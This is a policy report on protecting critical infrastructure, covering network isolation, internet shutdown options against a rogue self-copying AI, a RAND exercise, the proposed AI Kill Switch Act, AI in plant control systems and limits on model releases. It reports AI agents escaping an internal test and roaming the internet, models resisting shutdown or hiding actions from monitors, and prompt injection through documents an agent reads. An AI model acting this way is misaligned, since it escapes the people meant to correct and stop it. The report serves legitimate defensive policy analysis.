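In 2018, Singapore gave its 11 critical sectors an order of preference for handling connections to unsecured outside networks, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Press Statement on the Government Lifting the Pause on New ICT Systems*. Operators should first try to remove every such connection. If they have a strong reason to keep one, they should make it one-way, for example with a data diode. If information must pass both ways, it should go through a secured gateway.

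How far a sector can follow this advice depends mainly on how much of its service consists of exchanging information with others.

| Sector | What must stay connected | What can be cut | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | Outgoing readings and contact with the grid's control room | All inbound data links to safety and security systems | Keeping track of thousands of digital devices |
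| Large grid operator | Substations, neighbouring grids and dispatch orders | Office links and remote staff access | Balancing the grid needs other companies' data every few seconds |
| Small water system | Wells, tanks and the treatment plant, with each other | Public internet access and standing vendor logins | Few staff, little money and lines that belong to a phone company |
| Hospital | Patient records, laboratories, drug references and outside specialists | Direct web access on most work computers | Doctors need outside information while treating patients |
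| Payments | Other banks, the central bank, shops and customers' apps | Office access to the central ledgers | Exchanging messages is the service |
| Air traffic control | Radar and radio sites, flight plans, weather data and neighbouring centres | Public internet and office networks | Sites spread across a country share the same data |

A nuclear plant can follow Singapore's strictest advice for its most important systems, as the US plants with one-way links do, but a payment network can't, because it works by carrying out instructions that others send it. As a compromise, South Korea's regulators for now let office software use the cloud but keep the core systems that process customers' credit data under strict separation.

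Air traffic control also depends on shared information. In January 2023 the US Federal Aviation Administration halted departures nationwide for well over an hour after contractors accidentally damaged a database of safety notices for pilots. Controllers cut off from such data could still use radar and radio to keep airborne planes apart, but would have to keep most others on the ground.

The small water system has an advantage over all the others because it needs almost no outside data to run its pumps. Its obstacles to isolation are practical, so money and a few days of skilled help could remove many of them.

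### Who can require it

CI Fortify is voluntary in both Australia and the United States. CISA can advise and assess operators, but it has no general power to order a company to disconnect or prepare to do so. Australia's critical infrastructure law, by contrast, lets the government direct an operator to act during a serious cyberattack.

In the United States, legal powers differ by sector. The NRC can enforce its cybersecurity requirements through a nuclear plant's licence. For the high-voltage grid, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, writes the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission makes them binding, with fines that can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards require owners of the more important control systems to draw a boundary around them and route outside traffic through controlled points, but they don't require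 an air gap. Local distribution companies, the kind attacked in Ukraine in 2015, mostly fall outside these standards and answer mainly to state regulators.

After the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, the Transportation Security Administration ordered operators of critical pipelines to segment their networks so that the pipelines can keep running safely when the office network is compromised. The order's purpose is close to CI Fortify's. The Coast Guard's rule requires ports and ships to segment their IT from their OT and to monitor every connection between them. *Understanding the Coast Guard's Cybersecurity Rule* (Baker and Echols, 2025) describes it as the first enforceable federal framework of its kind for the industry, with more duties phased in from January 2026.

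Water utilities have much lighter obligations. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and to certify every five years that they have done so. The law doesn't require any particular defence. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to go further by telling states to check the cybersecurity of control equipment during sanitary surveys, the regular inspections of water systems.

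Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, joined by two water utility associations. They argued that the EPA had created a new legal duty without following the formal process for making rules. The utilities also said that inspectors trained to look at wells and filters were poorly suited to judging computer networks. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

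The objection about inspectors was reasonable, but the withdrawal left small systems with no federal check on the default passwords and exposed controllers that attackers have since used. The American Water Works Association, one of the two groups that sued, has supported a body like the electricity industry's, in which utilities would write standards under the EPA's oversight. Congress would have to give those standards legal force.

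The HHS proposal would require segmentation for systems that hold patient data. In May 2026 it still wasn't final, and healthcare providers were objecting that it could cost billions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Health Providers Fret Over Cost of Cybersecurity in Privacy Rule* (2026). HHS estimated that it would cost healthcare organisations and their contractors about $2.25 billion a year. At $11.1 million per large data breach, the rule would have to prevent about 202 such breaches a year to pay for itself. There were between 302 and 725 a year in recent years, but HHS didn't predict that the rule would break even. The calculation covers the whole proposal, including encryption and stronger logins, not just segmentation.

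### Operators without a list of their connections or a budget

Critics of CI Fortify mostly accept its aims but doubt that operators can carry them out. In CSO Online's *CISA pushes critical infrastructure operators to prepare to work in isolation* (2026), James Winebrenner, who heads the network security company Elisity, says operators can't plan to work without outside companies until they can list those companies, and that most operators can't. Grove, who like Winebrenner sells products that help make such a list, also puts that step first.

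The Coast Guard, by contrast, expected owners to know already which vendors connect to their systems, because warranties and service contracts mention such access. It allowed 80 to 100 hours for a whole cybersecurity plan, including the network map. Companies replied that this was too low but gave no figures. The Minnesota attacks give the companies some support, because a utility can hold a contract that mentions remote access without knowing that the modem still has its default password.

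Richard Forno of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, told CSO Online that CISA's CI Fortify plan requires a great deal of standby equipment and that many companies won't pay for it. Companies have a weak incentive to buy it because much of the benefit goes to customers and neighbouring utilities. Forno also sees little new in the plan beyond ordinary disaster planning, which he says companies should have done long ago. This criticism is fair, although ordinary plans rarely assume three months without a phone company or a vendor.

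Operators received more advice than money in 2026. CISA offered assessments, guidance and exercises. In August more than 100 technology, security and financial firms, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter calling for better defence of critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks. The signatories asked for wider access to defensive AI and more government funding but promised no money of their own, according to *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026), published by the security research firm IANS. No hospital or water utility signed the letter. IANS adviser Summer Craze Fowler says access to frontier models won't help operators who have no staff to use them, and suggests subsidised defences and a corps of trained defenders. Her colleagues would first take control systems off public networks and separate them from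 office networks.

Securing small water systems would cost a modest amount by federal standards. Hammer counts about 50,000 community water systems in the United States. Giving each one $20,000, an illustrative figure that might be enough to replace exposed modems and set up secure remote access, would cost $1 billion. Congress set aside the same amount in 2021 for the cybersecurity of all state and local governments over four years, ending in fiscal 2025. Utilities can also borrow for security work from the state revolving funds, which lend federal and state money for water projects at low interest. A town that borrows usually has to repay the loan from its water bills, and it may need the same money to replace leaking pipes.

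## Shutting down the internet or the AI models themselves

Isolating plants one at a time would be too slow against an AI that had already copied itself onto computers around the world. Governments might then try to shut down the network it was using, or the AI itself.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, studied the most extreme scenario, in which an AI can survive without human maintainers, is spreading worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. He considered only measures that the United States could take alone, quickly and with global effect. That ruled out local steps such as cutting power to a data centre, although he thinks they would probably be better where officials can identify a specific target.

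### Three ways to shut down the internet

The internet consists of about 200,000 networks belonging to phone companies, universities, businesses and governments. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and traffic follows these announcements. If a network withdraws them, the rest of the internet can no longer reach it. Facebook accidentally did this in October 2021, and its services were unavailable for about six hours.

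Vermeer asks whether the US government could make the backbone companies, which connect all the others, withdraw their announcements together. The government would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would notice the change and might reverse it automatically. The plan also assumes that the AI could not set up its own fast routes through smaller or private networks, and Vermeer doubts this assumption.

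Another route is to disable the domain name system, which translates names such as a bank's web address into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this system, through nearly 2,000 machines worldwide. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore considers this the more feasible route.

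All 12 operators would have to shut down their servers, because any left running could go on answering. If each had a 95 percent chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 complied would be about 54 percent. The effect would also be delayed, because many computers keep copies of earlier answers. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. An AI that had stored the numerical addresses could still connect without domain names, while most people could not open their bank's website.

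The last option is to disconnect the physical equipment. The world has more than 1,500 active exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another. More than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned, and such cables reportedly carry over 99 percent of internet traffic between continents. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect everything in any useful time. Doing so would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement between countries. Satellites and the private cables of large technology companies would still carry traffic.

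A partial disconnection would slow the internet without stopping it. Like a volume cap, it would hinder an AI trying to copy itself but do much less to stop existing copies from coordinating.

### Why the AI would survive a shutdown

Each of these routes would leave the AI running on every computer it had already reached. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown could contain it but not remove it. People would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise the search without the internet. If they missed one copy and reconnected, the AI could start spreading again.

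Vermeer also looked at two alternatives to a shutdown. One is setting off nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics. But buildings would shield many computers, the power grid might suffer badly, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The other, using a specialised AI to hunt down the rogue one, would do less damage. He thinks this is relatively more likely to work but still speculative, because an AI free enough to defeat the rogue one might also escape control.

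He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, so governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on prevention. He calls the analysis preliminary. Much of the result also follows from his assumptions, since an AI that can build its own routes will defeat most plans that depend on blocking the usual ones. A weaker AI that relied on rented servers would be easier to stop, but officials could do that by cutting off those servers and leaving the internet running.

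### What a shutdown would cost

A shutdown would harm many of the services it is meant to protect. Vermeer mentions industrial control systems, finance, public safety and traffic control. Small water utilities could lose contact with their pumps. Power companies could not rely on the phone as a backup for dispatch orders, because many calls now travel over the same networks as internet traffic.

Canada experienced a small version of an internet shutdown in July 2022, when the phone company Rogers made a mistake in its routing settings and cut off more than 12 million customers, most of them for about a day. Debit card payments failed across the country, and many people could not call 911. The repair took longer because Rogers' own staff relied on the failed network to reach each other.

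Some governments have shut down the internet in their own countries. Egypt did so for five days from late January 2011, during the protests against President Mubarak. It could do this because a few providers carried most of the country's traffic and all of them had to obey its orders. Nobody would have that control over the whole world's internet. Even in Egypt, one provider, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for several days, and some Egyptians reached foreign providers by dialling them over ordinary phone lines.

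The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated that the Egyptian shutdown cost at least $90 million, or $18 million a day. At that rate, a year-long shutdown would have cost between 3 and 4 percent of national income. The estimate covers only lost revenue from phone and internet services and leaves out tourism, online shops and call centres.

In a 2016 study for Facebook, the consultancy Deloitte estimated that a shutdown in a highly connected country would cost $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. For the United States, with about 340 million people, that is roughly $800 million a day. Deloitte's estimate is modelled and a decade old. Applying the OECD's estimate of 3 to 4 percent of GDP to the current US economy gives about $2.5 to $3.3 billion a day.

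Neither estimate includes the harm to people if a water system fails or a hospital cannot look up a patient's allergies. Both assume that the rest of the world stays online. During a global shutdown, a country could not ask foreign banks, suppliers or software companies for the usual help.

Preparation can reduce the damage from a shutdown. When Iran cut most of its links to the outside world for about a week in November 2019, many domestic banking and government services kept working on a national network it had built beforehand. Iran cut the links to control its people, but a utility that can already work in isolation could keep running through a shutdown in the same way.

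### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might approach such decisions. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe a two-hour exercise run four times, starting in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people acted out a meeting of the US president's senior national security advisers. Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest.

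In the first of the exercise's two rounds, a huge cyberattack had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were taking place abroad. Without knowing who was responsible, the participants had to decide whom to suspect, whether to use military force, and whether to shut down digital systems to contain the damage. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

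Each suspect called for a different response:

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a move against Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly across borders | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly prepare for war with China while asking it to help lock down networks, so a wrong guess in the first round could have ruined the response in the second. Participants in all four runs wanted the government to trace AI-enabled attacks faster.

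They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, and agreed on strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Isolating plants would also belong on this list.

The participants found that they did not know what to unplug. They wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure but had none, so they started from the government's list of critical sectors. They doubted that the government could carry out a widespread shutdown and asked for ways to switch off only the riskiest systems. Some wanted physical switches built into the machines, in case an attacker had taken over the software. Fear of further attacks made them more willing to accept drastic measures, although they had no estimates of the harm those measures would do.

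Four runs of a game can show which questions experienced people ask, but not whether their answers would work. RAND wrote the scenario, and the second round removed the uncertainty that had made the first so difficult. In a real crisis, that uncertainty might last for months, and officials might never get an answer that everyone believes.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

If the AI still runs on its developer's computers, stopping it there would do far less harm than shutting down the internet. In July 2026, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Some developers have voluntarily paused their models, but MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue* notes that no rule requires them to be able to switch a model off.

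The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to do the following:

- stop the model from answering requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
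- shut the model down completely

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through CISA. It would have to consider a graduated system that begins with slowing a model down. An agent that needs three hours to break into a network at full speed would need 30 hours at a tenth of that speed, which would give defenders more time to notice it. The department would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A utility or hospital that depended on the model might need a backup or an earlier version.

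In an emergency the department could order a company to act, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the government would have no button of its own, since the company would carry out the order. The department could act after any of these incidents:

- A model sabotages an instruction to shut it down.
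- A model hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure.

The company could ask the department to reconsider, and later go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 days' revenue for a company that earned the minimum $500 million a year, but about 15 percent of one day's revenue for a company that earned $50 billion, so a large company could afford to disobey for a while.

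Lieu says the government needs options between doing nothing and a complete shutdown. Existing tools are blunt. About a month before the bill appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu argues in an opinion article that officials should not have to invent a procedure during an emergency.

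Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the law quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His point about speed is strong, because the bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident, and an official who learns of an attack after two weeks can do little about it. But the company's own staff could use the required controls immediately, without an order, so the duty to have them may matter more than the government's power to demand their use.

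The draft bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July 2026, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The sponsors must therefore have started work on it before they could have read about the attack, although *Reason* also calls the bill a hasty reaction to it.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The bill's prospects may improve then, because Democrats will control both chambers and have elected Lieu to their House leadership. Moran also co-chairs a new cross-party group on AI safety, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). But Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats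 set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on which proposals could become law, and President Trump has opposed measures that might hold the industry back.

### Models that a developer cannot switch off

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in an internal test. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill also applies only to systems that a company already offers to others, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved.

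A shutdown would have stopped those agents, because they ran on OpenAI's servers, but noticing them was difficult. The opinion article *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. The bill requires a company to be able to stop a model but does not mention drills or round-the-clock monitoring, though the department could perhaps add them in its rules.

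The table applies the bill's text to five kinds of attack.

| Situation | Could the government order a shutdown? | Would that stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| A released model resists its developer's shutdown command | Yes | Yes, if the developer can still cut off its computers |
| An unreleased model escapes from an internal test | Doubtful | Yes, while it runs on the developer's servers |
| A criminal uses a hosted model against a water utility | Perhaps, but probably only after 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Yes, but the company could suspend the account earlier |
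| An attacker downloads an open-weight model | Only for the developer's own service | No |
| A thief copies a model's weights | Only for the developer's own service | No |

Under the bill, when the department updates the definitions of which companies and systems the law covers, it would have to consider how developers make their models' weights available. It could use that power to cover more developers, but no rule can recall weights that people have already downloaded. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag only months behind the frontier in hacking ability, so shutting down a hosted model would not deprive attackers of its abilities for long.

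In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu gives recent hacks by AI models as the reason for acting quickly. These were closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. The bill is better suited to hacks by such models than to theft of their weights. If a model gained access to its own weights, the government could order the developer to act, but the order would not affect a copy on someone else's computers.

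A stolen frontier model would still need powerful hardware, so the thief would probably have to own or rent part of a data centre. If someone could find that copy, cutting the power there would stop it. The bill does not require companies that rent out computers to look for stolen models.

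## Keeping AI out of control systems

People who want to slow AI deployment often want developers to hold back powerful models. They may also want the companies and towns that run infrastructure to delay adding AI to their control systems, or never add it. An operator can make that choice without waiting for a law like the AI Kill Switch Act.

### What AI does in plants now

Infrastructure operators have relied for years on security software that uses AI to spot malicious activity, according to a workshop report from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The two kinds of AI that now matter most for control systems are machine learning models, which use patterns in past data to make predictions, and large language models (LLMs), which read and write text and can direct agents.

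According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies, predictive models typically run inside the control network, some on the PLCs, while LLMs typically run on the office side, sometimes on data that the plant has sent out. The table groups the uses by how close they come to the machinery, with illustrative examples.

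| Use | Example | New risk | New connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicting tomorrow's demand for water | Errors when conditions change, for example when a factory opens | Weather and customer data coming in |
| Fault detection | Warning that a pump is vibrating oddly | Missed faults, or so many false warnings that staff ignore them | Sensor data going to a vendor or a cloud service |
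| Operator advice | Suggesting a response to an alarm | An invented answer that staff believe | A link to the model's host |
| Direct control | Changing a chemical dose without approval | A mistake reaches the equipment before anyone notices | Permission to send commands to PLCs |

Direct control by AI is spreading. Lee (2026), who heads the industrial security company Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that some owners of battery, solar and wind farms are exploring AI agents, and that pressure from boards and investors is shortening the time for tests. Hackers have already reached this kind of equipment. In December 2025 a group that Dragos calls ELECTRUM attacked Poland's small-scale energy sources, including the systems that manage renewable power. Dragos also holds this group responsible for the Ukrainian blackouts.

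AI could also cause an outage without an attacker. Gartner analyst Wam Voster predicts that badly configured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, according to Computertrends' *Chybující AI*. His example is a model that mistakes a rise in electricity demand for instability and disconnects whole regions. The date is a guess, but the example is plausible because some grids already use AI to balance supply and demand.

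An operator may acquire AI without choosing to, because some control equipment now comes with AI built in, and that AI may need an internet connection to work. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that good segmentation removes most of this risk, since a network that allows only approved connections will block the AI's outside traffic. But if the AI needs that traffic, blocking it disables a feature the operator paid for. Segmentation also doesn't stop employees from pasting plant data into ChatGPT on office computers, which the magazine reports some do.

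### The joint guidance of December 2025

The nine agencies come from seven countries, and their guidance is voluntary. They organise it under four principles:

1. Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff to question it.
2. Decide whether a given use in OT is worth the risk, and what the vendor may do with the data.
3. Set up governance, with clear responsibilities and tests on equipment that isn't running the plant.
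4. Build in human oversight and a way to carry on when the AI fails.

The second principle comes closest to an argument for waiting to adopt AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell operators to check first whether an established tool would do the job. If AI still looks best, the operator should set measurable goals before buying. In their fictional example, a system that warns of generator failures 30 days ahead has to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent.

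They also want operators to compare an AI system's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a utility has 40 pumps, two of which develop a fault each year, and a model checks each pump weekly, for a total of 2,080 checks a year. Even with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, staff would make about 21 wasted inspections for two useful ones. This may still be worthwhile if a failed pump costs far more than an inspection.

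Human oversight is simple when the AI only recommends changes, because a person reviews each one under the plant's usual approval process. It is much harder when the AI adjusts equipment itself. A system that changes a chemical dose every ten seconds makes 360 changes an hour, and an operator who spent 30 seconds on each would need three hours to check one hour's work. In practice the operator would stop checking or approve everything.

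The guidance therefore suggests safety thresholds and independent sensors that bring a person in at certain points. A water utility might let the AI move the chlorine level between 0.8 and 1.2 milligrams per litre, as measured by a meter that the AI can't alter. At either limit, the PLC would return to its ordinary dosing rule and call an operator. One of the agencies' main demands is that every process using AI can return to ordinary automation or manual operation, and that staff know how to bypass the AI.

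The fallback works only if people keep the skills to use it. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills, and suggest training staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the feel of a vibrating motor. Lee adds that a vendor could suddenly disappear if the AI market crashes, so operators should ask now whether they could run without its product.

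The agencies also advise against several practices:

- **LLMs in charge of safety.** LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They can invent facts, and because developers usually build in some randomness, a model that gave the right answer in a test may give a different one later.
- **Permanent access from outside.** The plant should push data out to the AI, so that the AI has no standing route in.
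- **Unsupervised control.** Operators should limit how far AI controls equipment without a person in the loop.
- **Sharing sensitive plans.** Network diagrams and control logic keep their value to attackers for years, and an outside company's model may store what it receives.

The guidance does not ban any use of AI outright or set a limit on unsupervised control. Companies that sell AI-based security products, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to it. Their influence may partly explain its focus on managing AI, although the agencies would have had trouble banning tools that many plants already use.

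### Vaughan's ban

Erik Vaughan would go further, letting nothing into a critical system from outside and barring anyone from installing AI inside the isolated network. According to Computertrends, he points out that vendors now offer agent platforms for "fully disconnected" use in critical infrastructure. He also objects to GridOS Data Fabric, a product from the equipment maker GE Vernova. It runs on Microsoft's cloud and links control systems to office IT so that companies can use AI on control-room data.

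Vaughan would let a model read a plant's data through a one-way link but never write to the control system, so it could not act as a controller, an operator or an agent with access to valves. He cites December guidance from CISA and the US National Security Agency, which recommends passing plant data to a separate AI system. The guidance also accepts small models running on programmable logic controllers, which his rule would exclude.

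He replies to the objection that this would hold back innovation by saying that critical systems are not the place for it. But he overlooks useful innovations in those systems, such as a better leak detector in a water network. His rule makes the most sense for LLM agents, because someone could plant instructions in the documents and logs an agent reads, and the agent would then follow them. This attack is called prompt injection. An intruder in an isolated plant also can't use a frontier model over the internet, but may be able to use a capable model if the operator has installed one there, with the hardware to run it and permission to use the network.

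The case for keeping AI out of control systems is weaker for a small model that monitors a pump's sound and switches on a warning light. The model can make mistakes, but it can't open a valve. Vaughan said he fears what AI can reach, not AI itself, and by that standard this model is harmless. Banning only AI that can send commands would keep most of his rule's protection and more of AI's benefits.

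### The case for AI as a defender

Small operators have few people to watch their networks, and AI software that looks for intruders at night could make up for some of that shortage. This is partly why officials such as Sean Cairncross want more AI in infrastructure.

AI can also find flaws that people have missed. Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, which retells a Financial Times analysis, reports that in August 2026 American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find weaknesses in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, and that some had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. Playtech's *Infrastructura critică a SUA, amenințată de atacuri cibernetice în lanț* reports that Anne Neuberger, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, argued in 2025 that AI could examine old infrastructure systems better than traditional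 methods, at a time when CISA was losing experts.

One of Lee's figures seems to support the defenders. Industrial companies with thorough monitoring of their control networks contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. But Dragos sells such monitoring, and companies that buy it probably have larger security teams too. The figure also compares more monitoring with less, so it does not show whether AI improved the result.

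Vaughan's own evidence partly supports monitoring inside the gap. He cites a CISA report on election systems, which found that an "air gap" was often only assumed and that CISA's testers took full control of the network within hours or days. An operator who wrongly believes a system is air-gapped needs some way to notice an intruder.

The operators that most need help from AI are the least able to use it. CSET's workshop participants concluded that differences in money, staff and data strongly affect who can adopt AI and manage its risks. An AI detector, for example, needs staff to install it, tune it and respond to its alarms. CSET suggests that better-equipped operators share staff and vet products for the others, which may help a small town more than buying its own AI.

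### What an isolated plant can use

The strongest models run in their developers' data centres, and a plant with no outside connection can't reach them. Isolation that keeps attackers out therefore also stops the plant from using the most capable AI for defence. South Korea's regulators faced the same trade-off when they loosened network separation so that banks could use AI for security. A plant can run a smaller model on site, send its data out through a one-way link, or do without AI.

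A local model keeps working when outside network connections fail. A model of about 20 gigabytes fits on a USB drive and can run on one powerful graphics card, but it is less capable than a frontier model. Larger open-weight models come closer to frontier performance, but they need specialised servers that can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Staff also have to carry every update across the air gap, and a malware scanner can't detect hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model.

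A detector may also fail in an emergency, when the plant needs it most, because it learns what normal traffic looks like while the plant is connected. In an emergency, staff cut links, run pumps by hand and plug in spare controllers, all of which may look like an attack. The operator could reduce this problem by recording traffic during isolation drills and training the detector on it.

**One-way export** lets an outside AI analyze a plant's data but not control its equipment. If the AI finds something suspicious, an analyst phones the plant. The AI can't block an intruder automatically, and a lost phone line would delay the warning. The plant also loses some secrecy. The December guidance warns that a central store of operating data can help attackers plan a more precise attack, so the operator should send only what the AI needs.

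The AI's advice now reaches the equipment through a human operator. An intruder who falsifies the readings before they leave the control system could mislead the AI, and an operator who trusted its advice would then carry out the harmful action by hand. This attack is much slower than sending commands directly, and checking the actual gauge would often stop it.

**Doing without AI** costs least. Checking connections against a fixed list of permitted ones will detect an unauthorized laptop without machine learning. It won't detect an intruder who uses an engineer's workstation to send unusual but permitted commands, and a trained detector could do better there. For a small water system that has just taken its modems off the internet, the list is probably the best place to start.

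Using AI to search for flaws conflicts with isolation much less than using it to watch for intruders. Neuberger recommends "digital twins", replicas of a system on which people can test for weaknesses. An operator or vendor could put copies of the controllers' firmware and settings in a laboratory and have a frontier model examine them while the plant stays disconnected. The replica may differ from the real plant, and the laboratory has to protect it because a thief could use it to learn how the plant works. AI developers also restrict access to their strongest hacking tools, so a vendor is more likely than a town to get them.

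Someone then has to install the software fixes. According to Adevărul, US officials have linked hurried updates to recent outages at Microsoft, in US air traffic and on an internal National Security Agency network. An isolated plant can take more time to test each update.

### The EU's duties for AI safety components

Owners of critical systems in the United States face no minimum safety or security requirements specific to AI, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*. The European Union's AI Act sets such requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, but it doesn't ban AI from control systems. High-risk uses include AI that serves as a safety component in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

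The supplier of such a system has to manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, and make it accurate and secure. The system must record events automatically, and a person must be able to oversee and stop it. The operator has to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and give trained people the authority to oversee it. These duties overlap with the December guidance, but in Europe they will be legally binding.

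They will apply to fewer systems than the list of sectors suggests. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, explains that the operator must also be a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate EU law. A small utility without that status could install the same product free of these duties. The AI must also directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm. The firm gives examples from the draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026:

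| Counts as high-risk | Does not count |
|---|---|
| AI that monitors traffic and changes the lights | AI that only gives traffic managers information |
| An AI pressure sensor in a water system | AI that predicts gas pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| AI that looks for anomalies threatening grid stability | AI that looks for hackers on the grid's networks |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) exclude cybersecurity tools and AI that only improves efficiency or cost. A system that runs pumps when electricity is cheapest might therefore escape the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, although it controls machinery directly. Excluding cybersecurity tools suits operators who want AI defenders, but it is hard to justify in a plant where security software can block commands, because a tool that mistakes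 a genuine controller for an intruder could stop a pump. These exclusions may change, since the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers delayed the duties because both the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the Act were late. They chose fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are still unfinished.

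The delay gives operators time to prepare but also a reason to buy early. A high-risk system that is on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the Act unless its design later changes significantly. Because the exemption applies to each type and model, a supplier could apparently keep selling an unchanged 2027 model for years without meeting the Act's requirements. Public authorities, however, must bring even their older systems into compliance by 2 August 2030.

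## Slowing the release of powerful models to give defenders time

Keeping AI out of a plant doesn't stop attackers from using AI against it. Some people therefore want developers to delay training or releasing their strongest models, or to give defenders access first. Utilities would then have more time to replace exposed equipment and separate their networks before attackers gained new hacking abilities.

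A developer can hold a model back by postponing pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Once the model exists, the developer can limit which staff use it, offer it only to selected defenders, or block its hacking features and sell it to everyone. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI took all of these measures in 2026.

### Early access for defenders and blocked features

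Anthropic gave the firms in Project Glasswing access to Claude Mythos Preview before other customers. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post otherwise hostile to the company, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that it had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

By November Anthropic was selling one underlying model in two versions, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, but software called a classifier screens requests and diverts those for breaking into systems or writing attack code to an older model. Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has looser limits. Business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without vetting through a product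 that searches their code for flaws, which gives them its findings but not a general hacking assistant.

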